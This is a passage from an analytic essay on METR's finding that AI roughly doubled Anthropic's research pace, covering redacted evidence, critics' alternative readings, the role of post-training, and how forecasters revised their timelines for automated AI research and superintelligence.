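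METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra pace, then AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. A loop strength of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 would be enough to explain these numbers under the feedback formula. This is only a rough guide, because the formula describes where progress settles after a long time, but it shows that METR's result is compatible with a loop that can't yet sustain itself.

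Most of the evidence for the 80% is not public. Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes the parts that METR could share. Researchers at Anthropic credited AI with large gains in their areas. One said that promising directions had emerged because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. The faster trend also began around the time Claude became able to program alone for hours. By August, according to Anthropic, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research from start to finish under human supervision, compared with almost none early in the year.

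The change in slope is poor evidence for AI's role. If AI assistance grew gradually, the slope of the scores would probably have increased gradually too, but it doubled around one month. METR also thinks, plausibly, that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. The case for AI's role therefore depends mainly on the interviews and the data that Anthropic withheld.

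METR found no sign that algorithms, chips or data would block further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more details arrived. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if employees finish their own tasks 12 times as fast, the company won't progress 12 times as fast, because they still have to wait for training runs and for one another.

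### Redactions and rival readings

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that its conclusions depended on redacted material, but not what that material was. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement for the claim that matters most here. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

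The philosopher Toby Ord read the public scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in scores. In round numbers, suppose the index used to rise 10 points a year and rose 19 in the latest year. If 5 of those points came from the larger run, the underlying pace was 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one, which matches Ord's figure. METR's finding about training computation doesn't fully rule out his explanation, because a company's total computation can grow steadily while it uses an unusually large share on one model.

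Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, rather than on the scores. METR had also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version gave a figure of about two. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. These checks make a calculation error unlikely, but they do less to answer Ord's objection, which concerns what caused the steeper line and whether it will last.

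Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. The company may partly have been catching up, or its models may have been less closely tuned to the benchmarks. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report, lists METR's reasons why its estimate could be wrong. The estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, because causes other than AI may have mattered more than METR thinks, or because Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes missed real gains, as in mathematics, where growth in scores has not sped up much even though models have gone on to solve some of the most famous open problems.

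This has practical consequences for Anthropic, which had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI let it make two years of progress in one. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up below a factor of 2. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Later in November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications.

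### What the study says about elicitation

The gains METR measured came from new models. According to The Indian Express, the unreleased ones finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. The rising scores are therefore, at most, evidence that AI helps people train better successors, not that a model can keep improving while its weights stay the same.

These results don't show how much of the improvement was elicitation in the broader sense that includes reinforcement learning. Neither Anthropic nor METR has published a breakdown of the gains among pretraining, reinforcement learning and scaffolds. METR had separate data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, so at least a rough breakdown is probably possible.

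Ord's point about Mythos suggests that a larger training run mattered. But three training runs ended within about four months, and developers usually keep a base model for most of a year, so some of the three models may share a base and differ mainly in post-training. Nobody outside the company can confirm this.

A rough calculation shows how large the gains from sources other than computation must have been. Suppose Anthropic used to match the industry averages, with training computation growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grew 13.5-fold. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow about 140-fold a year (13.5^1.9). If computation still grew 4.5-fold, everything else would have to contribute a factor of about 31 instead of 3. Pretraining is unlikely to have become ten times better at using computation in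 that sense, so much of the gain probably came from reinforcement learning and related methods, which can raise scores on checkable tasks with far less computation than a larger pretraining run.

An earlier speed-up fits that explanation. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability accelerated around when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML V2, did not. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The comparison is weak because the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. But it suggests that at least one recent acceleration came from better post-training and more computation per answer, and did not extend to every kind of task.

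Elicitation also affects the loop indirectly. A model's usefulness as a researcher depends on its scaffold and on how long it can run, so drawing more out of today's model speeds up work on the next one. Companies are investing in this. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Some of the acceleration at Anthropic may therefore have started with better use of existing models, even though it shows up in the scores of new ones. A company could measure this effect by keeping one model in use for several months, improving only the scaffolds and the computation it gets, and tracking how much faster the research goes.

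### How forecasts changed

Before METR's study, most forecasters had expected a speed-up of this size to come later. A simple model by Kwa from February 2026, included in METR's *Notes*, predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that AI companies would double the speed of their research in early 2028. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gave a probability of over 60% that AI would be able to build its own successor without people by the same date.

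The scenario AI 2027 placed a speed-up of this size in early 2027, and Rodriguez notes that progress may therefore be a few months ahead of it. The scenario's supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, gave April 2028 as its central date for the last milestone, when AI would make research about 2,000 times as fast, but its range ran from June 2027 to after 2100. According to a note added in December 2025, the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

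Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After reading METR's report, he said he had been seriously wrong and that this had substantially raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one or two years. Shlegeris now puts the chance that a company builds superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

Both men were responding to the same report on a single company, so their revisions are not independent. If Ord is right about the 1.4, or if the gains are confined to tasks that are easy to check, both may have moved too far. Their new forecasts also depend on the loop getting stronger. A doubled pace that stayed at double would fit the progress forecast for the next ten years into five, but it would not produce the runaway growth that the shortest timelines assume.
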